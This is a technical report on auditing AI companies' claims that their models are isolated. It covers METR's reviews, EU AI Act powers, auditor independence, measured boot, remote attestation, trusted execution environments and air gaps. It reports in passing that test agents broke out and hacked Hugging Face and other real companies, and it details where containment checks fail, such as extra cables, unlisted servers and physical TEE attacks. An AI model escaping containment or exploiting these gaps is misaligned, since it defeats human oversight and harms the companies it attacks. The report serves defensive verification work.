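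METR's reports on Anthropic from November 2026 deal with a different subject, the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which of them rested on redacted material. Readers therefore know where to be cautious, but they can't check the reasoning.

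### What the European Commission can demand

OpenAI and Anthropic both invited their investigators in, but the European Commission can investigate without an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or deeper means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

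Under the Act, providers of the most powerful models must also protect the physical infrastructure those models run on, so questions about isolation are arguably within the Commission's remit. But the articles on evaluating models concern access to the model and information about it. They don't provide for an inspector to enter a data centre and trace the cables, which verifying a claim like the one about the 46 machines would eventually require.

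The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The argument looks strongest for the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it was never intended for production. It looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. One objection is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real companies. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins.

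The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to The Next Web, it had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to be lenient with the operator, the most familiar being payment. Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. At level 3, they require someone other than the audited company to pay.

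Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture would fail that requirement. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while conceding that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has a commercial relationship to protect whatever the terms of the audit. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said that evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company.

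METR is in a better position on money. It took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also recently raised about $71 million in commitments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it still isn't independent. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the job. He also objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

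There is some reason to doubt that friendship has softened METR's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on the same research risks did not adequately support its conclusion. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, and OpenAI chose its investigators too. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An auditor who can lose access at any time will also find it hard to carry out surprise checks.

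Control over the text varies, even between projects by the same evaluator. For its November summary on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who also changed some of its emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. The most protective terms cover six METR employees who have been working inside Anthropic since October. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian), Anthropic can't veto publication and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

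Redaction could particularly damage a finding about isolation. The list of permitted connections is usually non-public, so under terms like OpenAI's the company could remove it and leave only the statement that the auditor found no other route out. Readers would then see an audited claim that the system is isolated, without learning which connections it still allows. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing with the company at the start that the published finding will describe the permitted connections, at least in general terms.

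Some conflicts of interest also matter less when another auditor can repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A judgement about whether a model is dangerous depends heavily on who makes it, but a second auditor with no ties to the company can try the same connections if the claim names the machines and routes and the company lets them in.

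## Checking what software a machine started with measured boot

The company with 46 isolated servers depends on software to keep its claim true. A firewall program blocks connections that aren't on the agreed list, and other programs keep the logs that the auditor will read. The auditor can't rely on a server's own report of what it is running, because an altered operating system can produce a false report. Measured boot partly solves this problem. As a server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece and stores the result in a separate chip before letting that piece run, so altered software can't prevent its own hash from being recorded.

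### The start-up chain

When someone switches on a server, its processor first runs firmware, which is software stored on the main circuit board. The firmware prepares the memory, disks and other hardware, then loads a small program called the boot loader. The boot loader finds, loads and starts the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel then starts everything else, including the firewall and the company's own programs.

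The main standard for measured boot is the *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware. It requires each boot stage to hash the next one before handing over control. If someone has altered the boot loader, the firmware records the altered version's hash before it runs. The altered boot loader can then record a false hash for the kernel, but it can't remove its own hash from the record. An auditor can therefore rely on the record up to and including the first altered component, but not beyond it.

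The first code to run is the root of trust for measurement. The standard requires it to be a part of the firmware that can be changed only by means the manufacturer controls. If this code is malicious, it can record whatever hashes the auditor expects to see. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement* (2020), a draft companion to the standard, explains that people have to trust this component because "its misbehavior cannot be detected" by measuring or observing it. Relying on that trust is acceptable when the worry is a careless operator, but it is a serious weakness against a state that can corrupt the hardware supply.

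### How the security chip combines the hashes

The chip that stores the hashes is a trusted platform module, or TPM. It has a set of numbered registers, each of which holds one value the size of a hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the chip a new hash, which the chip combines with the value already there. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) gives the rule, which for measured boot amounts to:

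> new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean the chip joins the two items end to end before hashing them. The start-up registers return to their initial values only when the whole machine restarts.

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this toy version uses two-digit numbers. Each update multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the fingerprints are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader and 78 for the kernel.

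1. Firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the register holds 12.
2. Boot loader: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so the register holds 29.
3. Kernel: 7 × 29 + 78 = 281, so the register holds 81.

The table compares this normal start with two others.

| Start-up | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: firmware, boot loader, kernel | 12 | 29 | 81 |
| Altered boot loader, with fingerprint 46 | 12 | 30 | 88 |
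| Same components, with the kernel before the boot loader | 12 | 62 | 79 |

Changing the boot loader's fingerprint by one changes the final value, even though the kernel is the same. Changing the order of the fingerprints also changes the final value, which would not happen if the chip added them together.

The toy version isn't secure because it has only a hundred possible values, so an attacker could easily find an extra fingerprint that brought the altered machine's register back to 81. A well-designed hash prevents this.

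A real machine spreads its measurements over several registers. Under the 2023 standard, register 0 covers the manufacturer's firmware, register 4 the boot loader, register 7 the secure boot policy (explained below) and registers 8 to 15 the operating system. The division is mainly for another use of the chip, releasing a stored secret only if particular registers hold the expected values. The Trusted Computing Group notes that an outside checker would need only a few registers.

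### Secure boot refuses software, and measured boot records it

*Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that measured boot only records the next component's hash so that somebody can verify it later, while secure boot, a separate feature, verifies the component before running it. A machine that uses only measured boot will therefore record the hash of malicious firmware and then run it. Secure boot blocks software without an acceptable signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes how the manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key and stores the matching public key in the device's read-only memory. At start-up the device checks the signature and refuses to load firmware that fails.

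Secure boot protects a machine better than measured boot does, but it gives an outside auditor less evidence. A machine that started normally may have had secure boot switched off, or it may have accepted signatures from a key that the operator added. The auditor also can't tell from a valid signature which version ran, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature.

Using both features solves part of this problem, because measured boot records the secure boot policy in register 7. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how the company does this on its Azure cloud servers. Before a server can handle customers' data, an internal service checks that secure boot was on and that the lists of accepted and revoked signatures were correct. It also checks the keys that control who may change those lists and confirms that debugging tools, which can give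 access to a machine's memory, were off at start-up.

### Reading the event log

An auditor can tell from a register's final value whether something differs from what they expected, but not what differs. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log that records the hash and a description of each measurement. The log can be long. *PCR Boot Events*, published by the open-source networking project strongSwan, reproduces one with 136 measured entries from a machine running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

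Some entries cover settings as well as programs. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, GRUB, a widely used boot loader, records every command it runs and the options it passes to the kernel. An auditor could therefore notice that an operator had started an approved kernel with an unapproved option.

The log sits in ordinary memory, where software could edit it, so the auditor must first check it against the chip. The auditor feeds the logged hashes through the update rule and compares the results with the chip's register values. The chip can sign those values so that the auditor can check them remotely. In the toy example, a false log might list the approved fingerprints 12, 45 and 78, which give 81. If the chip holds 88, the log is wrong. A match shows that the log contains the hashes the chip received, in the right order for each register. It doesn't guarantee that the descriptions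 beside the hashes are accurate, because some descriptions aren't used in the calculation.

Next, the auditor compares each hash with a reference value, which is the hash of an approved component. This is a separate check because a log can be accurate even when the machine started the wrong software.

### Choosing the reference values

The manufacturer is usually the best source of expected measurements for firmware. The Trusted Computing Group describes a signed file of these measurements, called a reference integrity manifest, that the manufacturer produces for a machine as it leaves the factory. The manufacturer can add a platform certificate, a signed description of the individual machine that identifies its TPM and its manifest. On delivery, the customer compares the machine's measurements with the manifest, makes any changes it needs, and records new measurements as its own baseline.

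NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) describes a working prototype of a similar process for laptops and servers. The vendor stores a signed record of the parts in each device, and the buyer compares that record with the actual parts on delivery and periodically during use. In the server phase, the team added monitoring that improved detection of swapped components and changed firmware. The project did not cover undocumented changes to the operating system.

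An auditor of the 46 servers therefore needs other reference values for the kernel and for whatever company software the machines measure. A snapshot of a server that the company says is in good order would show only whether the machines have changed since the snapshot. If the original setup included a hidden program, every server would still match the snapshot. A better approach is to get the software from its publisher, or build it from source code the auditor has examined, and then compute the hashes independently.

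The Trusted Computing Group says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. The group suggests that vendors could undergo one thorough audit that all their customers rely on. Vendors could also publish the software they deploy, using a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can quietly change. The log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious version, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. AI companies probably won't want to publish their internal software, so an auditor may instead have to examine it under confidentiality terms and keep the hash.

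### Handling updates

Legitimate updates change hashes too. In the example, an engineer connects a laptop every Tuesday to install updates, so the hashes could change every week. The auditor should get the new hashes from the software's publisher before each update. If the auditor copied them from an updated server instead, they would be approving whatever the engineer had installed, including anything that wasn't on the list.

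The two sides also need to agree how long the old values remain acceptable. Updating 46 servers may take a few days, during which both versions are legitimate. After that, a server still starting the old version should count as a mismatch, particularly if the update fixed a security flaw. According to the Trusted Computing Group, checking that fixes have reached machines is one of the main uses of this kind of evidence. The check works only after a restart, though, because the log describes the software that the server last started with. If the engineer replaces a file on Tuesday and nobody restarts the server, the log will still show the old version on Wednesday.

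Firmware designers can make these comparisons easier by separating stable measurements from those that change at every start. *Measured Boot*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes putting changing data in its own register so that people can calculate in advance what value the register with the stable measurements should hold.

### Responding to a mismatch

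A mismatch is a reason to investigate but isn't proof of cheating. If the log agrees with the chip but contains an unfamiliar hash, the auditor knows which log entry to examine. The cause could be an update, a new expansion card or a changed setting. The order of measurements can also vary between models from the same manufacturer, which changes the final values even when every component is approved.

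If the log doesn't match the chip, the auditor can't rely on the log until somebody explains the mismatch, which may be harmless. Dasharo, another open-source firmware project, warns that failing to reconstruct some registers doesn't necessarily mean the firmware is faulty, because the programs that start the operating system keep adding their own measurements.

The Trusted Computing Group advises that a machine with mismatched values needs remediation, but reinstalling the software could destroy evidence an auditor needs. Microsoft cuts off all communication with an Azure server that fails the check, investigates the cause, and only then repairs the server and lets it rejoin. An auditor should ask for the same sequence and copy the log before anyone makes repairs.

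Operators of AI systems have a strong reason to dispute failed checks. The Trusted Computing Group notes that large AI clusters have almost no slack, and that one bad signal can lead operators to wrongly reject hardware worth millions. Staff would also learn to ignore a measurement system that often raises false alarms. The auditor and the operator should therefore agree in advance which mismatches take a server out of service and who decides whether an explanation is good enough.

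An auditor should count a server with no measurements as unverified, in line with NIST's approach to missing evidence. The 2023 standard lets manufacturers give the machine's owner a setting that turns measuring off, but the firmware must then disable the TPM. If the firmware tries to measure a component and fails, it must put an error value into the start-up registers so the failure doesn't look like a clean result.

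### Management controllers and GPUs

The Trusted Computing Group wrote this standard for personal computers. The same chain works on servers, but a server contains other processors with their own firmware. One is the management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. It often has its own network port, so it matters to an auditor checking for isolation. The standard requires the main firmware to try to detect such a controller and record details such as its type and version. In some cases, it only recommends recording the controller's own code.

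The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, takes a broader approach. Its secure boot guidance covers authenticating all changeable firmware in a server's devices, including the firmware of the management controller and smaller controllers on the board.

GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, also run their own firmware. The SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) protocol lets a component prove its identity to the rest of the machine and report hashes of its firmware. The 2023 standard recommends that the main firmware record these hashes for built-in components that support SPDM, and notes that a later version may require this. The Trusted Computing Group reported in 2026 that new AI accelerators were adding support for SPDM.

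For now, an auditor can't assume that a server's log covers its GPUs. Every entry in the log might match its reference value even if the GPU firmware has no entry. The auditor needs to compare the log with a list of the server's parts and note which parts have no entry. A missing entry for the GPU firmware is especially important if the operator claims a hardware limit that the firmware is supposed to enforce.

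### Published failures and corrections

In September 2011, a security company found the first known malware written for the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. NIST cited the growing threat that December when it published draft guidelines on measuring this firmware, *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011). Wilkins says in *Firmware Integrity Measurements and Attestation*, a talk for firmware makers, that the industry did not widely accept or implement the guidelines. NIST contributed the material to the Trusted Computing Group and retired the draft in October 2024.

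The Trusted Computing Group has also corrected gaps in its own standard. Firmware could add measurements after the operating system had collected the event log, so the group added a second log for late entries. Some entries identified firmware only by its memory address and length, which made it hard for auditors to tell what the machine had measured. The group introduced a format that includes a description. It also restated a rule about when an expansion card's setup program should trigger a restart, because the rule matters for security and some firmware on the market didn't follow it.

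### What a perfect result leaves open

The auditor has strong evidence about which software the 46 servers started with if every server produces a complete log, the logs match the values recorded in the chips, and every hash matches a reference value from a good source. This holds only if the chips and the first code to run are trustworthy.

Measured boot provides much less evidence about what happened after start-up. The Trusted Computing Group's standard leaves further measurements to the operating system once it takes over. A program launched an hour later leaves no trace in the firmware's registers. Ruiloba Portilla notes that operators can extend the chain so that the operating system measures applications too. On Azure, Microsoft also enforces a policy on which drivers and other privileged programs may run after start-up, and violations alert its security team. An auditor who relies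 on such a policy should check that the measured software includes it and that the operator can't turn it off later.

Restarting a server in front of the auditor produces a fresh record of that start only. The record contains no information about programs that ran in memory during the previous month, and the restart may erase traces of them.

Approved software can also have flaws. In the OpenAI incident, measured boot would probably have shown nothing wrong when agents first broke into the internal service, because the service could have started from exactly the files OpenAI had approved. Measured boot can also miss a mistaken setting, like the one that left Anthropic's test machines online, if the machine doesn't measure that setting or if the people who drew up the reference values made the same mistake.

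Measured boot also misses some hardware changes. If someone installs a new network card with its own start-up code, an entry should appear in register 2, which covers code from added devices. But if someone plugs a cable into an existing port on the server, the software and its hashes stay the same. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that trust in a machine depends on assumptions about its surroundings, including its routers and physical protection. The auditor would have to inspect the server itself to find the cable.

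## Checking a machine's signed account of itself with remote attestation

The start-up measurements from the 46 servers are weak evidence if the operator collects them and sends them to the auditor, because the operator could send values from another machine or from last month. Remote attestation makes this substitution much harder because the security chip in each server signs the measurements, and the auditor can check the signature from another building.

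### One exchange with one server

Suppose the auditor wants to check server 17. Its TPM holds a private signing key that should never leave the chip. The manufacturer has issued a certificate, a signed statement that lets the auditor link this key to a genuine chip.

1. The auditor's computer picks a random number, say 5093, and sends it to the server. Engineers call this number a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce together with its register values. In the toy example of measured boot, a normal start left 81 in the register, so the chip signs 81 and 5093 together.
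3. The server sends back the signed values, the certificate and the event log.
4. The auditor makes four checks.

| Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Signature | Whoever holds the private key signed exactly these values |
| Manufacturer's certificate | The key belongs to a genuine chip, not to software imitating one |
| Nonce | The signing took place after the auditor sent the number |
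| Reference values | The measured software is an approved version |

If the operator resends last month's answer, the signature and certificate pass but the nonce is wrong. If the server started with the altered boot loader, the first three checks pass and the fourth fails, because the chip signed 88.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a device may have taken the measurements long before signing them. If server 17 last restarted in February, a signature made today covers start-up measurements from February. The server's state can also change just after the chip signs. A signed timestamp can replace the nonce, but it requires a clock the auditor can trust, which many trusted execution environments lack.

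All four checks depend on the private key staying secret. Ruiloba Portilla contrasts this with secure boot, where the device stores only a public key and has to stop anyone from overwriting it. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign whatever values the auditor expects. The risk begins in the factory, because some manufacturers generate the key outside the device and copy it in.

### Who checks the evidence

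RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, is the usual source for the vocabulary of attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. In its terms, the server is the attester and its signed measurements are evidence. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. The verifier compares the evidence with those hashes, and the relying party acts on the result.

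In the simplest case the auditor is both verifier and relying party. But a chip maker or cloud company may run the verification service and give the auditor only a signed "pass". The auditor is then just a relying party and has to trust the service.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange remote attestation. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. An auditor who doubts the operator should prefer the background-check model and choose the verifier. If the operator both supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, it is largely checking itself, even if every signature is valid.

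### Trusted execution environments on processors

Measured boot doesn't stop an administrator from reading a server's memory or changing a program while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to protect code and data from the machine's owner. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines.

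A TEE can produce its own attestation. On Intel's TDX, the signed statement includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial state, four registers for software loaded later, and 64 bytes that the software inside can fill, often with the auditor's nonce. Intel lets the verifier choose what to check, including the signature, the measurements and whether the protective components are recent enough. When *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) compared Intel's attestation with AMD's, AMD's covered only the launch, so an auditor would have learned less from it about software loaded afterwards.

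A TEE keeps outsiders from reaching the program inside it, which is almost the reverse of what a sandbox does. The program can still send data anywhere its network connection allows, so the phrase "runs in a secure enclave" in a configuration report is no evidence of isolation. A TEE can support an isolation claim indirectly if the operator runs its firewall or traffic logger inside one. The auditor can then confirm that the approved version of that software is running and that administrators can't easily alter it, but would still need other evidence that all traffic passes through it.

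### What GPU attestation covers

Aarne explains that GPUs and network chips, like ordinary processors, can already prove to third parties that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. This helps because measured boot may leave GPU firmware out of a server's event log. If that firmware enforces a hardware limit, an auditor can use attestation to check that the GPU is running the approved version, but not that this version enforces the limit correctly.

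Some GPUs have their own TEE. It works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so the auditor needs valid evidence from both. The industry uses the term "confidential computing" for running code in TEEs on either kind of chip. According to Aarne, this lets a third party verify the code running in the protected environment, and other checks can build on that.

A server with eight GPUs is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. Each part produces evidence about itself, which a lead component collects and passes on. The auditor should compare the attestations with the parts list, because seven valid GPU attestations from an eight-GPU server leave one GPU unchecked. A GPU's identity and firmware version also don't show which machines its network cables connect to.

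### Running a benchmark inside a trusted execution environment

AI companies rarely want to hand over a model's weights, and auditors don't want companies to see their test questions in advance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that keeps both secret.

The TEE starts from published software, creates a fresh key and attests to both. After checking the attestation, the company uses the key to send its encrypted model, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, test code and test data. That statement goes into a public log. Later, a user can send a question to a model in another TEE, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. The user receives the answer with a signed statement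 linking it to the audited model and its score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave and ran a higher-precision version on a GPU.

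| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Higher-precision model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At the enclave's speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) takes about nine minutes, compared with five seconds on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their figures give that ratio for the processor without an enclave, and about 48 with one. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and they expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. They also noted that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 didn't support several GPUs working together, which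 would rule out models too large for a single GPU.

The design also allows a company to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with signed proof that the compressed model came from the full one. This doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The accuracy figures are a reason for caution, although the two versions also differed in how much text they could process at once.

Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, which also runs the data centres. The same audit could run on several vendors' hardware so that each party could choose which result to believe, but each additional vendor adds another TEE that could leak the model if broken.

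The most useful idea here for an auditor of isolation is binding a result to the exact software tested. If the auditor ran a connection test this way, the operator couldn't alter the result or swap the test program, but the result would cover only the connections available to that enclave.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it may send the request to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks those servers first. Apple keeps a transparency log with the hashes of all the software that runs on them. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log can read it. If Apple installed unlisted software on a server, phones should refuse to send it anything.

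Apple also publishes the software itself, so researchers can compare it with the log and look for flaws. It provides tools for running a slightly modified copy on a Mac and pays for important findings. The servers have no remote shell, the usual way for an administrator to type commands into a distant machine, and only predefined logs and metrics can leave them. Researchers can check the published software for violations of both rules.

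Outsiders cannot check everything. Apple may take up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software behind it, so phones could be using a version that no outsider has examined. It also publishes only part of the source code. The public log makes secret changes to the servers riskier for Apple, but Apple makes both the servers and the phones that check them, so users still have to trust the phone.

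In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), outsiders can also inspect the software layer beneath the virtual machines, which Apple and Google developed as open source.

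Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. A phone could therefore check which software a server was running, but the phone's owner had no public information about the server's location.

### What attestation leaves out

Private Cloud Compute is meant to protect users' privacy, which depends more on a server's software than on its location. An auditor checking isolation also needs to know where the server is and what it is connected to. Rezabek and colleagues observe that existing attestations for protected virtual machines certify what code is running, but not where. These attestations also don't cover the wiring. As with measured boot, adding a cable leaves the hashes unchanged, so all four checks would still pass.

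Attestation also doesn't reveal machines that nobody checks. All 46 servers on the auditor's list can pass attestation while an unlisted 47th relays their data to the internet.

The certificate shows only that some genuine chip signed the statement, not which server the chip is in. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, and so needs to know the keys of its individual machines. An auditor can similarly visit the room once, record the public key of each of the 46 servers and reject answers signed with any other key. But the operator could later move a server to another building, and it would still give the right answers.

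### Physical access and the manufacturers' position

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all academic studies, showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some protections of Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including the secrecy of attestation keys. According to SecurityWeek, the consequences extend to NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing.

The manufacturers say their products are not meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to list the first two findings in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the third finding. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers the attack out of scope.

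Intel (2026) has since published a technical paper on what its processors protect. It distinguishes a basic mode from one that adds cryptographic checks on the contents of memory.

| Threat to data in memory | Protection against software | Protection against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Yes | Partial |
| Changing it | Yes | None in the basic mode, partial in the stronger mode |
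| Replacing it with an older copy | Yes | None |

An auditor should therefore ask which mode the servers use. Intel says the stronger mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors, gives additional protection against the kind of attack in the Battering RAM study. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that attackers need physical access to exploit. AMD issued these fixes even though it considered the flaw out of scope.

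Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well a platform's owner protects it physically. It is now working on a way to identify that owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named organisation, such as a cloud company. The auditor's software would check that the machine's identifier in this statement matches the one in its attestation. The proposal is a draft, and the statements would come from owners or cloud companies, not from Intel. According to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, a first version of Intel's tool for the scheme extracts the identifiers.

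### When the operator owns the building

Manufacturers designed these products mainly for cloud computing, where a customer rents a server from another company. The customer worries about intruders and curious administrators, but assumes that the cloud company won't physically attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They add a second signature, from a security chip that the cloud company vouches for, to show that the protected virtual machine is running on that company's hardware. They built this scheme on Google's cloud and proved that it resists attempts to pass off another machine's attestation, provided the data centre's owner is honest. They consider this condition reasonable because a cloud company that attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

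An AI company that owns its data centre may have no such incentive. It makes the claim and also controls physical access to the servers, and if the claim is false, it may gain by hiding that. A signed statement of ownership wouldn't help, since it would accurately name the company the auditor doubts. The statement would be more useful if the AI company rented its servers from a cloud company with no stake in the result. Even then, the auditor should look for other ties between the two, because large cloud companies often invest in AI companies.

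A careless operator has no reason to attack its own chips, so attestation is good evidence of which software its servers started with. Attestation also works well when the concern is an AI system acting against an honest operator, because software can't open a server case without help. If the operator might be dishonest, a valid attestation from an unguarded room is much weaker evidence. University researchers carried out the 2025 attacks, so an auditor shouldn't assume that only a state could do so.

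Apple's original design for Private Cloud Compute, which counts attackers with physical access among the threats, is a partial model for an operator that owns the building. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the hardware again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives the certificate that phones require only after these checks. The system also hides users' identities when assigning requests, so an attacker who compromised one server couldn't use it to target a particular person.

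That last protection does little to help an auditor of isolation, because a single compromised server may be enough to break the claim. The outside observer is more relevant, because an auditor who watched the operator install the 46 servers would have much better reason to believe later attestations, as long as there was also evidence that nobody had opened the servers since.

### Aarne's proposal for a whole data centre

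Aarne proposes extending attestation from individual chips to an entire data centre and combining it with physical security that outsiders can verify. The components would attest to their identity and software. Tamper-evident cameras accessible to third parties would show what happened around the components, and verifiable access controls would record who had entered.

Suppose server 17 stops responding at 2:10 one morning and returns half an hour later with every hash unchanged. From the attestations alone, the auditor can't tell a power fault from somebody opening the case. The access log shows a technician entering the room at 2:05, and the cameras show them replacing a power supply in server 17's rack. To hide something worse, the operator would need to falsify several records and keep them consistent. Doing so is harder if each system commits to its records as it makes them.

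Aarne wants the system to reveal as little as possible about the operator's work. For example, a company might prove a model's general architecture without disclosing its weights. He also expects commercial benefits, including greater trust from customers and more secure deployment abroad. Operators might therefore install much of the equipment before any regulator requires it.

Aarne says that researchers still have to develop the protocols and the physical security. He argues that governments can't require such a system or make agreements about it without precise standards. An auditor would also need to check the room in person at the start. Cameras and access logs can help show that nobody has changed the wiring since then, but they can't rule out an extra cable to the outside that was already there when the cameras went in.

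## Inspecting an air gap

A cable doesn't show up in a server's start-up measurements or attestation, so somebody has to go into the room and look for it. If the room has an air gap, no data cable should lead outside. The 46 servers in the example aren't air-gapped, because they send requests to a model that runs elsewhere. But suppose the company moves the model onto some of those servers, disconnects the line to the API and tells the auditor that the room now has an air gap.

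### Telling an air gap from other kinds of separation

People use the term loosely. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, call their AI terminal air-gapped even though it receives data over a one-way link. In NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, the US nuclear industry's trade group describes critical systems as isolated from the internet by either air gaps or hardware devices that separate them from office computers. When an operator says that a system is isolated, the auditor therefore has to ask which of these arrangements it means:

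| Arrangement | Connection to the outside | What an inspector would find | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
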